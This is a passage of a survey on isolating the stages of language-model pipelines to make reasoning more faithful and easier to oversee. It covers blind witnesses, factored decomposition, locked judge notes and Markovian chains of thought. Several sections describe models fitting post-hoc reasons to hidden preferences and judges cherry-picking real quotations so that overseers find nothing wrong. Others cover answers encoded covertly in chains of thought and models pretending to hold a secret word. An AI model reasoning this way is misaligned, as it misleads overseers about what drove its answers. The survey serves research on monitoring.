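This time the answer was "salt". The arbiter sees all the text but not the image, so it knows only what the witness wrote about the image. Under its prompt, the arbiter should trust a witness that contradicts the caption with confidence above 0.7, and may rely on the caption if the confidence is below 0.4 or the witness couldn't see the relevant detail. The program enforces the barrier but not this preference for the witness, which is only an instruction in the prompt.

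### How GPT-5.1 scored

These are GPT-5.1's scores on the 499 unusual images. The image-only condition and the blind witness's report involve no caption, and the captions in the other conditions are false:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image and question only | 26.3% |
| Image and caption together (joint) | 7.9% |
| Joint, with step-by-step comparison | 48.1% |
| Joint, with a stronger instruction to rely on the image | 50.5% |
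| Blind witness's report used as the answer | 49.7% |
| Two calls, witness sees the caption | 63.7% |
| Two calls, witness doesn't see the caption | 84.2% |

In the joint condition, GPT-5.1 adopted the caption's false claim in 92.0% of cases. With two calls and the barrier, it did so in 8.4%.

The witness's report scores poorly by itself partly because it is a description rather than an answer. In another case, the question was about an ancient warrior's equipment and the image showed an electric guitar. The witness, here Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, reported the guitar and listed typical spears, swords and shields. The arbiter reduced this to "electric guitar". Lai and Huang can't say how much of the arbiter's 34.5-point contribution for GPT-5.1 comes from weighing the report against the caption and how much from turning a description into a short answer.

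A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers. One of the researchers checked 719 of its decisions and accepted 718. However, the researcher relied on reference answers that Gemini had written and nobody had independently verified.

A blind witness can help only if the model detects the unusual detail. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) found that models usually do. They showed ten models images such as a blue banana and asked about the colour. Probes could read the colour in the image from early layers almost equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". The wrong answers in these tests came from what the models had learned about bananas. A barrier can't remove those learned expectations, so they can still mislead a blind witness.

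### What staging adds and what isolation adds

Lai and Huang call the version in which the witness also reads the caption the "leaky witness". It has the same two calls and the same arbiter as the full procedure, so the difference between them estimates the effect of isolation. The difference between the leaky version and the joint prompt estimates the effect of staging:

total gain = (leaky − joint) + (blind − leaky)

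For GPT-5.1, this is 76.3 = 55.8 + 20.5. The same subtraction for all six models gives:

| Model | Joint | Leaky witness | Blind witness | Staging, in points | Isolation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% | +55.8 | +20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% | +19.4 | +8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% | +15.1 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% | +33.9 | +4.4 |
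| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% | −13.3 | +3.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% | +14.7 | −5.2 |

Staging helped five of the six models, and it helped each of them more than isolation did. GPT-5.1 is the only one for which the barrier made a large difference. Lai and Huang give no margin of error for this comparison. With 499 cases, two independent scores in this range can differ by about five points through chance alone, so the small gains, and Kimi's loss, may not be real. (Comparing the two versions case by case would give a tighter estimate.)

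The isolation figures may also overstate the barrier's benefit. The leaky witness's prompt told it that the caption might contain important information and instructed it to "use it to help identify objects". A witness that saw the caption with a warning about it might have done better, which would make the barrier's benefit smaller.

"Staging" here covers more than the extra call. In a control experiment with GPT-5.1, the first call described the image and the second used its "best judgment" to settle any conflict with the caption. This scored 11.8%, barely better than the joint prompt. A single call scored 73.5% when the prompt told the model to list what the image shows, list what the text claims, say whether they conflict, and then answer. That was better than two calls with a leaky witness. For GPT-5.1, most of the improvement came from instructions about how to treat the two sources,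 and the full procedure with the barrier scored about 11 points higher than the best single prompt.

The second call can also make a pipeline fail, even when the first call is properly blind. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), a vision model described a video frame without seeing the claim about it, and a 3-billion-parameter language model judged whether the description supported the claim. The judge rejected all 40 claims with a strict prompt, including near word-for-word matches, and none with a softer prompt.

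### Questions about what is usual

Part of the gain from staging comes from the wording of Lai and Huang's questions. One question is which utensil people typically use to eat soup. The image shows a fork, so "fork" is correct and "spoon" is wrong, although "spoon" is a good answer to the question as written. The arbiter's prompt resolves the ambiguity by specifying that the question is about this image rather than what is typical.

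The results with true captions suggest that the wording of the questions matters a lot. When the caption accurately described the unusual scene, GPT-5.1 scored 17.8% in the joint condition, lower than with no caption, and 79.4% in the two-call procedure with the barrier. Because the captions were true, this gain of more than 60 points can't come from protection against false text. However, the leaky version uses the same arbiter prompt, so the wording affects the estimate of staging much more than the estimate of isolation.

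### Putting the image first in the same call

Putting the image before the text in a single prompt takes less compute and is also meant to make the model process the image first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* with three vision models and three speech models. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the order of the image or recording and a conflicting description.

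Moving the image or recording from before the text to after it raised the share of answers that matched the image or recording by 9.8 to 28.1 points across all twelve combinations of model and dataset. For example, Qwen2.5-VL answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from the image alone. Adding a false description after the image lowered its score to 28.3%, while adding the description before the image lowered it to 45.0%.

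In a model that processes tokens from left to right, a description that comes after an image can't affect how the model encodes that image, but the answer comes after both and can draw on either. The model hasn't committed to anything about the image by the time it reads the text, so ordering the material within a call can't replace a barrier. Putting the image last worked better, but Qwen2.5-VL still scored far lower than it did without the description.

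### When the text was worth reading

Even a false caption helped some models. Lai and Huang suggest that it can act as a scaffold by indicating what kind of thing to look for. Qwen3-Instruct scored 56.2% with no caption and 77.8% with a false one. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with no caption, 48.3% with a false caption that Gemini had made less specific, and 7.9% with the original, detailed one. In one case, Qwen3-Instruct recognized a screwdriver in the joint condition, but the two-call procedure returned "no tool visible". If the witness misses or misnames something, the arbiter can't look again.

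The source of the captions mattered too. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new false captions for 100 of the unusual images and tested four models:

| Model | Joint | Joint, stronger instruction | Two calls, blind witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 84% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 84% | 78% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88% | 83% | 72% |

The joint prompt was best for three of the four, and for GPT-5.1 a stronger instruction did about as well as the two-call procedure. Lai and Huang report no leaky version for these captions, so the effects of staging and isolation can't be separated. In a separate analysis of the original cases, they tried a simple rule for deciding case by case whether to use the two-call procedure, but the rule did worse on average than always using the procedure. They recommend testing the options on a small sample from the model and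 text source in question.

How much a barrier costs depends on how often the text is right. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, gave ten models 240 chest X-rays, each with one finding to identify from a list of twelve. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4% from the image alone, 70.8% with a reliable preliminary note and 10.8% with a misleading one. If a share p of the notes is reliable, reading them beats ignoring them when

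0.708p + 0.108(1 − p) > 0.304

which holds when p is above about 0.33. This threshold flatters the notes, because the reliable ones came from the radiologist's report on the same X-ray and so largely gave away the answer. With the patient's earlier reports, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% when they were reliable and 15.4% when they were misleading, and the threshold rises to 58%.

The threshold rises further when a model does better from the image alone. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a chest X-ray was normal. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the image alone, 83% with the patient's own text, and 18% with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. By the same calculation, showing the text improves average accuracy if it belongs to the right patient more than about 75% of the time. A hospital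 would normally match text to patients far more reliably than that, so showing the text would improve accuracy on average. The argument for a barrier is that, in the rare case of a wrong file, the model would repeat the file's error and appear to confirm it.

A two-call system lets the arbiter use the text later, which should reduce the harm of withholding it from the witness. Lai and Huang's arbiter makes limited use of the text because it is prompted to side with a confident witness. Giving the arbiter the text also can't help when the first step needs it, as when a judge has to check an answer against the user's requirements. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a model that judges another model's answer and sends back a report for revision. One round of revision lowered the share of requirements the answers met from 84% to 70% when the judge hadn't seen the user's instruction,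 and raised it to 88% when the judge had.

### Separating forecasters

A forecasting experiment also held the number of calls fixed while changing the information each call received. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 250 prediction-market questions over two rounds. When all three read the same documents and exchanged their probabilities, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.1815 (lower is better). When each copy had some documents of its own, and they exchanged arguments and sources but no probabilities, the score was 0.1647.

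Withholding only the probabilities, with every document shared, produced most of that gain (a score of 0.1649). On a second set of 231 questions, withholding only the probabilities hardly helped (0.2426, compared with 0.2433 for the ordinary exchange), but splitting up the documents as well improved the score to 0.2212.

### What the witness's report gives an overseer

If a model with both the image and the caption answers "sugar", an overseer can't tell whether it missed the salt or recognized the salt but followed the caption. A witness that sees only the image helps distinguish these failures. If the witness reports "sugar", the caption didn't cause that error, because the witness never received it. If the witness reports "salt" and the final answer is "sugar", the error arose in the second call.

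In these records, GPT-5.1's arbiter scored higher than the witness's report would have as the answer in 185 of the 499 cases and lower in 13. Qwen3-Instruct's arbiter raised the score in 150 cases and lowered it in 52, so a developer would have good reason to examine its arbiter call. In Lai and Huang's tests, the two calls took about 1.5 times as long as one.

The barrier also prevents the report from being post-hoc reasoning in defence of the caption. The report could still be a post-hoc defence of an everyday answer, because the witness sees the question and has learned what people put in coffee. A user's question can also contain the claim that the program is meant to withhold, for example by asking how much sugar is in the cup.

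The witness's confidence score is less informative. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5's saved answers, Lai and Huang simulated a rule that accepts the two-call answer only when the witness's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise uses the joint answer. Accuracy stayed near 79.9% for every threshold up to 0.85 because the scores were bunched at the high end. Such scores are of little use to an overseer choosing which reports to check.

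A model overseer may repeat a report's conclusion. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents filed reports and an auditor had to work out which step had introduced a fault. Each report that raised an alarm gave observations and named a suspected step. In one set of runs, when no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time. Deleting the line with the suspected step raised this to 45.2%, and giving the auditor the original documents instead of the reports raised it to 60.3%. When an agent had named the right step, deleting the line lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

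If w is the share of cases in which no agent names the right step, deleting the line helps on average when 41.2w > 14.7(1 − w), that is, when w is above about 26%. In those runs, w was 59.5%. Lai and Huang's arbiter is in a similar position to Arslan's auditor because it has the witness's report but not the image. An overseer who keeps the image with the report can check the witness directly.

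## Sub-questions answered apart and notes fixed before the verdict

A program can split a question into parts and send each part to a separate model call that doesn't see the rest. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether this makes a model's final answer depend more on its written reasoning. They gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of reasoning.

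### One question, three ways

One worked example in their prompts is a question about the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The options are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

In ordinary chain of thought, a single model call writes both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning in the example names LeBron James as the record holder, then Savannah Brinson as his wife, and concludes that the answer is Brinson. The second step already contains the answer, and the model has all four options in its prompt when it writes that step.

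Breaking a question into sub-questions within one context changes only the format. The model writes and answers each sub-question in turn, in a single call that includes the original question and its options.

In factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a fresh context that doesn't include the answer options. A planning call first reads the question and writes three sub-questions, with placeholders for the answers it doesn't have yet. Given only "Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record?", the model answers LeBron James. The planning call puts that name into the next sub-question, and the model answers in another fresh context that his wife is Savannah James. In a third, it gives her maiden name as Brinson. A final call then receives the original question, the options, and the sub-questions with their answers, and picks an option.

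### What separate contexts changed

Radhakrishnan's team adapted two tests from Lanham and colleagues, one that cuts the model's reasoning short and one that inserts a mistake into it. The truncation score in the table is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. The team also tried to bias the model by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the correct answer in every worked example.

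| | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy, user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy, every example is "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

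The middle column helps separate the effect of the format from that of the barrier. The question-and-answer format accounts for most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes, but it did not reduce the effect of the user's suggestion. With sub-questions in one context, the suggestion lowered accuracy more than it did when the model answered directly without reasoning (16.6 points). Separate contexts reduced the loss to 9.2 points.

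Isolation has this effect because a call that answers a sub-question has no information about which option its reply will support. If someone replaces LeBron James with another player, the next call looks up that player's wife, and nothing in its context can correct the error. In a single context, the original question is still present, so the model can return to the answer it would have given anyway.

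The final call's prompt probably helped too, because it told the model to defer entirely to the sub-answers, which it said had been "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy". The prompts for the other two methods just asked for the most likely answer given the reasoning. Separating the effect of isolation from that of staging would require testing the same final prompt with and without the barrier. Even with this instruction, only a third of the answers changed, although the researchers judged that over two-thirds of the altered chains contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer.

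### Sub-questions that cannot stand alone

Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points compared with using the same format in one context. On a set of elementary science questions, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% the model got by answering directly after a few examples. It did better than direct answering on questions that combine several facts.

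Some of the loss comes from sub-questions that make no sense by themselves. If the planning call asks for "the dog's name", the next call lacks the context to identify the dog and should reply "Unknown". The prompt included an instruction to quote whole passages where necessary, but the model sometimes left out the context and then asked the same unanswerable question again.

This failure can look like an improvement. In another test, users described their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. A model that ignored those views should disagree with the user about half the time. With factored decomposition, the model disagreed in 14.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% with ordinary chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as a success, because the sub-questions had probably failed to bring out the user's views, leaving the model less to agree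 with.

### Checking a draft without seeing it

The same barrier can help a model check an answer it has already written. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, plan questions that test its claims, answer those questions, and then revise the draft. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York lists Hillary Clinton. It correctly answers Chicago when asked separately where she was born, and removes her from the revised list.

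In the joint version, one call plans and answers the questions with the draft in view. The two-step version answers them in a new call without the draft, and the factored version gives each question its own call. The researchers withheld the draft because models tend to repeat errors that are already in their context. These are the shares of listed names that were correct, using the 65-billion-parameter Llama model:

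| | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% |
| Factored | 32% | 22% |

Hiding the draft helped on both tasks, but answering the questions separately made little difference. The method is better at deleting doubtful claims than at finding true ones. On the first task, the factored version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.79, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

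Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, where eight open models checked their own solutions to problems in maths, science and common sense. The models caught 55% of wrong solutions when they reviewed the whole solution directly, and 59% when they planned questions and answered them without the solution in view. They accepted correct solutions equally often under both methods.

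Results varied widely between models around that average. Qwen 2.5 14B went from catching 21% of its wrong solutions to 52%, and accepted slightly fewer correct ones. The smallest Llama 3 model went from catching 77% of its wrong solutions to 54%, but it accepted 76% of its correct ones, up from less than half. The 70-billion-parameter Llama hardly changed. A wrong maths solution may come from a misreading that the model repeats in a fresh context, whereas a model that gives a wrong birthplace in a long list can often give the right one when asked directly.

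### A preference that looks for reasons

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to grade or compare other models' work, and they often ask the judge about each criterion separately. When a judge reads all the criteria at once, a good impression on one may raise its marks on the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore uses a separate call for each criterion in its main runs. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking criteria in batches is more efficient but less accurate.

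A judge can also form a preference from something irrelevant, such as a label showing who wrote a text, and then find merits to justify it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing the labels while keeping the texts the same. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries of 1,000 documents. In the main tests, both summaries were paraphrases written by the same model. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The labels credited summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software that extracts sentences.

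If the verdict changes when only the label does, the label must have influenced it. If the verdict stays the same but the explanation changes, the judge may be fitting its reasons to the label. Tapwal's team measured how far apart two such explanations were by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (x and y) and computing

drift = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

The study reports average drifts of 0.75 to 0.81 for explanations of unchanged verdicts. Those figures are hard to believe, because unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on this formula. The figures may instead be the share of explanations whose drift exceeds a threshold, which the study also defines.

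A second measure scored whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. The averages were about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25–0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the rest, where 0.5 means no lean either way. The study compares these scores across labels but not with explanations written without labels, so the scores don't show that the labels changed the reasons and are weaker evidence than the verdicts.

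### Notes, then scores, then a ranking

Proof-Before-Preference ranks summaries in three steps. First, the judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, without giving a verdict. The program then locks the notes against editing, and the judge uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. Finally, the total scores determine the ranking.

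They compared this with a plain request for a verdict and with structured prompting, which told the judge to consider the same four criteria before deciding. Averaged over the five judges, these are the shares of verdicts that favoured summary 1:

| | No labels | Author labels | Irrelevant badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50.6% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Structured prompting | 14.5% | 78.6% | 57.7% |
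| Locked notes | 5.4% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

Structured judges called 76% of the pairs ties without author labels, but only 14% with them. Judges with locked notes called about 89% ties in both cases. When the researchers showed swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, the plain and structured judges changed 75–85% of their verdicts, while judges with locked notes changed 5–22%.

These results don't show that locking the notes caused the improvement. The published prompt for structured judging puts the verdict before the explanation, so those judges may not have written anything about the criteria before deciding. Writing the notes first could explain much of the difference. A control in which judges write notes first but can still revise them would show what locking adds.

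With the swapped labels, the structured judges chose summary 1 in 78.1% of cases, almost as often as with the original labels, even though the study defines the swapped labels as favouring summary 2. The labels affected the judges' choices, but if the judges favoured summaries credited to a language model, swapping the labels should have reversed those choices.

The tests also don't show that locked notes make a judge more accurate. Nearly all of the pairs were close to equal, so a judge that called every pair a tie would be right most of the time and unaffected by labels. A useful judge must also find the better summary when there is one. Tapwal's team compared language-model summaries with much worse ones from extraction software, and the judges almost always chose the better summary, but the team doesn't specify which judging method it used.

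The results for changes to the text itself may be the most useful, since a developer can delete a label. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant sentences, structured judges shifted 9–14% of their verdicts toward it, plain judges 4–11%, and judges with locked notes at most 2%. A more confident tone had similar effects. The tendency to call ties could also explain some of the robustness of judges with locked notes.

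### Choosing the evidence to suit the answer

A lock prevents a judge from rewriting its notes after it has chosen a winner, but a judge that already has a preference can still choose notes that support that preference. In the published prompt, the judge can see the labels while it writes its notes. The scoring instruction refers to the notes "above", which suggests that the summaries and labels also remain in the context during scoring. If so, the program enforces the order of the notes and the verdict, but relies on an instruction to make the judge base its scores on the notes.

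A judge that favours summary 1 because of its label can quote the clearest sentence from summary 1 and the clumsiest from summary 2. Every quotation is real, the scores follow from the notes, and the ranking follows from the scores, so an overseer who checks each quotation will find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, the overseer would have to look for passages that the judge left out, or run the judge again with the labels changed.

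A fixed checklist stops a judge from choosing its own criteria, though the judge still chooses the evidence and decides whether each item is present. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) convert a marking guide into a checklist once and reuse it unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text where it can. On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers rose from 0.44 with a simpler method to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the gain probably comes from calibration on 200 human-marked essays, which the simpler method didn't have.

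The planner in factored decomposition has even more freedom, because it writes the sub-questions. In one example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the question is when you should watch out for vampires, and the correct option is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. The planner began its sub-questions with "According to common folklore and mythology", so the separate calls returned answers about folklore. One answer even stated that vampires do not exist, but the planner still went on to write a sub-question about when to watch out for them given the folklore. The final answer was "in dark places". The planner may not have had a preference here, but a preference could shape the sub-questions in the same way.

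Luo and colleagues tested this weakness on 100 questions designed to bring out stereotypes. In three models, factored decomposition raised the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation cited, but only by 0.05 to 0.10, too little to rule out chance. In Qwen3.5-27B, 12 facts had much more influence than the explanations acknowledged. Factored decomposition did not lower that number, while the researchers' removal method, which deletes the facts that an explanation doesn't credit, halved it. They point out that the planner sees the full question, so a hidden influence can affect which sub-questions it generates.

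Combining the two methods by starting the final round of sub-questions from the shortened question gave the highest correlations for both Qwen models (0.89 and 0.84). For Gemma, removal alone did slightly better. A judge could work similarly, with the labels deleted and a separate call writing the notes on each summary before any call compares them. Tapwal's team haven't tested this, and notes written separately might cover different points, which would make the summaries harder to compare.

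## Hiding the question or the working state from a later stage

In factored decomposition, the final call still receives the original question, so it can ignore the sub-answers and answer directly. A program can prevent this by withholding the question from the final stage, which then has only the written reasoning to work from. That reasoning therefore shows what the answer is based on. In other systems, the model keeps private notes between the turns of a conversation and the user sees only its replies, so the material behind those replies is hidden from anyone who reads only the conversation.

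### From question to short text to answer

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to answer without the question in view. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its current state, which here is a short piece of text. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper.

A model reads the question, q, and writes a chain of thought, r, of at most 100 tokens for GSM8K and 50 for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The program then removes the question, and the same model predicts the answer, a, from the chain alone. It therefore draws the answer from p(a|r) instead of the usual p(a|q,r). If the answer depends on a number in the question, the chain must contain that number or something worked out from it.

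Training rewards chains that make the right answer likely:

R = ln π(a | r) − ln π′(a | r′)

Here π is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy of the original model, and r′ is the frozen copy's chain for the same question. If the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 after its own chain, and the frozen copy gives it 0.15, the reward is ln(0.60/0.15) ≈ 1.39. The model generates several chains for each question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The frozen copy's score is the same for all of these chains, so it cancels out when they are compared. The same weights also predict the answer, so the model learns to use its chains as well as to generate them. A penalty keeps the chains close to what the original model would have generated.

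In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the question is how much heavier it is. In its chain, the trained model restates both facts, divides 120 by 10, and subtracts the result from 120 to get 108 pounds. When adding fifteen numbers, the original model used its tokens for general advice about addition, while the trained one wrote out every running total up to 761.

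### The cost in accuracy

Viteri and colleagues also trained a comparison version whose answering stage could see the question. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Before training | Trained, chain only | Trained, chain and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
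| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Withholding the question lowered scores by between three and four points on average. Nearly all of that drop came from GSM8K (6.2 points) and MMLU (13.2 points). The differences on the other three benchmarks were within the margin of error.

The gains over the original model are harder to interpret. Its MMLU score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement must come from learning to work in this unusual format. The training also failed in some cases. Qwen3 4B's score rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0% to 0.5% on the sums.

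A text passed between stages can leave out information that the next stage needs. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020), one model wrote an explanation and another used it to choose an answer, seeing the options but not the question. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, and the second model has only this to help it choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Even when people wrote the explanations, adding the question raised accuracy by 6 and 12 points on two versions of this common-sense test. Viteri's reward penalizes such omissions, which may be why the frog chain repeats the facts of the problem.

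### Damaging the chain

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the chains by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, and cutting text from either end. They damaged between 20% and 100% of each chain and compared how much accuracy the two trained versions lost. The chain-only model lost 25.0 points more than the comparison model on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU, but 1.5 points less on the sums.

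Much of this follows from the design, since only the comparison model can go back to the question. The small difference on GSM8K is more informative. When the researchers replaced only digits, the chain-only model lost slightly less accuracy on GSM8K than the comparison model. Both versions apparently needed the numbers in the chain to solve maths problems, so removing the question made the model only a little more dependent on the chain. Removing it had the largest effect on ARC-Challenge, where a model is more likely to be able to answer without reasoning.

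It is also unclear what the chain contributed on the science questions. Cutting text from the front of the chain lowered the chain-only model's score by 43.9 points more than the comparison model's, while cutting it from the back lowered it by only 6.9 points more. The important text therefore came early, but it could have been either a summary of the question or the answer.

### An answer settled first and written down afterwards

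A model trained in this way may still recognize the answer while reading the question, write a chain that justifies and states it, then copy it in the answering stage. Damaging that chain would still change the answer, because the answer is stored there. The bottleneck makes the answer depend on the text, but it doesn't ensure that the model deliberated while writing it.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could compute the answer first and then write a chain that justifies it, but they consider this unlikely in practice, partly because a model can't work out a hard answer in the forward passes it spends reading the question. This argument is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, which the original model almost never got right. It is much less convincing for easy science questions, which Lanham's model could answer just as well without reasoning. The length limit doesn't stop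 the model from putting the answer to such a question in the chain, because an answer easily fits in 50 tokens. The limit prevents copying only in a separate task, where the model has 50 tokens to prepare for predicting the next 100 tokens of a Wikipedia article.

The reward doesn't discourage a chain from giving away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), a method for scoring explanations, treats an explanation as leaking if a reader can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. Viteri's training maximizes almost exactly this, the predictability of the right answer from the chain alone. A leaking explanation isn't necessarily bad, since a complete proof also gives away its conclusion, but the score can't distinguish a proof from a bare statement of the answer.

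Settling on an answer first may even produce a more useful explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared explanations from a model trained only to explain with those from a model trained to give an answer and an explanation together. On one version of the common-sense test, the second stage found the right answer 53.5% of the time with explanations from the explain-only model and 62.0% with those from the joint model. The researchers argue that a model has to predict an answer implicitly before it can explain one.

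In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg described the same problem in systems where one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. They call a selector dominant if it makes the decision itself and then passes on words that will lead the classifier to the same decision. In their example, a selector could base its decision on the word "Iran" in a film review but pass on only the word "disappointed". The classifier then depends on "disappointed", even though that word had no part in the selector's decision. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) adds that a powerful enough selector can encode its decision in which words it selects.

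A chain of thought could also carry an answer in a form that readers don't notice. Viteri and colleagues expect the penalty for unusual text to discourage this. They also found that, as training went on, Llama's chains increasingly helped three other models predict the answers to GSM8K problems, including GPT-2, which is probably too weak to decode anything elaborate. This is reasonable evidence against a code that only Llama can read, but weaker evidence of useful reasoning, because any model can copy the number from a chain that ends "the answer is 761". A better test would cut the chain before it states the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's reasoning helps another, finds that point by looking for the earliest segment that explicitly reveals the correct answer.

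Cutting the chain in this way would still not show when the model settled on an answer. Viteri's tests don't show this either, because they all begin with the finished chain. To find out, researchers could train a probe at the last token of the question, as Cox and colleagues did, and compare models before and after Markovian training.

### Blocking the question without deleting it

Later work has tried to keep the answer dependent on the chain while leaving the question in the context. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, warn that making the chain's text alone determine the answer from the start of training may produce "traces that simply reveal the answer". They first train the model on examples that include altered chains and misleading hints. When the trained model writes its answer, the software stops the answer tokens from attending to the question, so they can't draw directly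 on the question's activations.

The block did most of the work. In one test, the researchers replaced the chain with dots and counted how many answers changed. For Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions, the figures were:

| Version | Answers changed | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.2% | 92.2% |
| Special training only | 7.8% | 94.6% |
| Block only | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| Both | 63.6% | 94.4% |

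With the question blocked and the chain removed, the model sees only the answer options, so most answers should change. As with Viteri's tests, the high figure confirms that the barrier works but gives little evidence of how the model wrote the chain.

The barrier also leaves an indirect path from the question to the answer. The model computed the activations for each word of the chain with access to the question, and the answering stage can still use those activations. They may contain information about the question, or an early answer, that isn't in the words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count the question's influence through those activations as part of the chain's influence. An overseer, however, can read only the words. If the program instead deletes the question and passes the words to a fresh context, the answering stage receives only what the overseer can read.

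Deletion did worse in this comparison. Its accuracy was 93.8%, and replacing the chain with dots changed only 37.4% of answers. However, changing the question while keeping the chain fixed still changed 20.2% of answers in the deletion version. That is hard to explain if the answering stage never received the question, so the deletion may have been incomplete.

Hiding the whole of a true-or-false question also hides the statement to be judged. Wang and colleagues therefore blocked only 80% of the question's tokens on StrategyQA, a set of such questions. Accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 71.4% when they blocked all of them.

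### A secret with nowhere to keep it

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies games and role-plays in which the model has to settle on something early and keep it from the user. In hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses letters. The paper points out that standard chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning after each turn. A model may choose a word in its reasoning, but the next call receives only the public conversation, which contains a row of blanks.

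In November 2025 they played a word-guessing game with Gemini 3, whose interface showed a summary of its reasoning. On the first turn, the secret word in the summary was "GALAXY". When the player asked whether there was an A, the word in the new summary was "JUNGLE", and Gemini's reply was that there was none. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept playing as if they had a word, and their replies revealed that they had none only when the player asked directly.

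Baldelli and colleagues prove that a host of this kind can't guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Let s be the secret, H the public conversation so far, and x the player's next guess. The rules of the game determine the correct reply from all three:

y = R(s, H, x)

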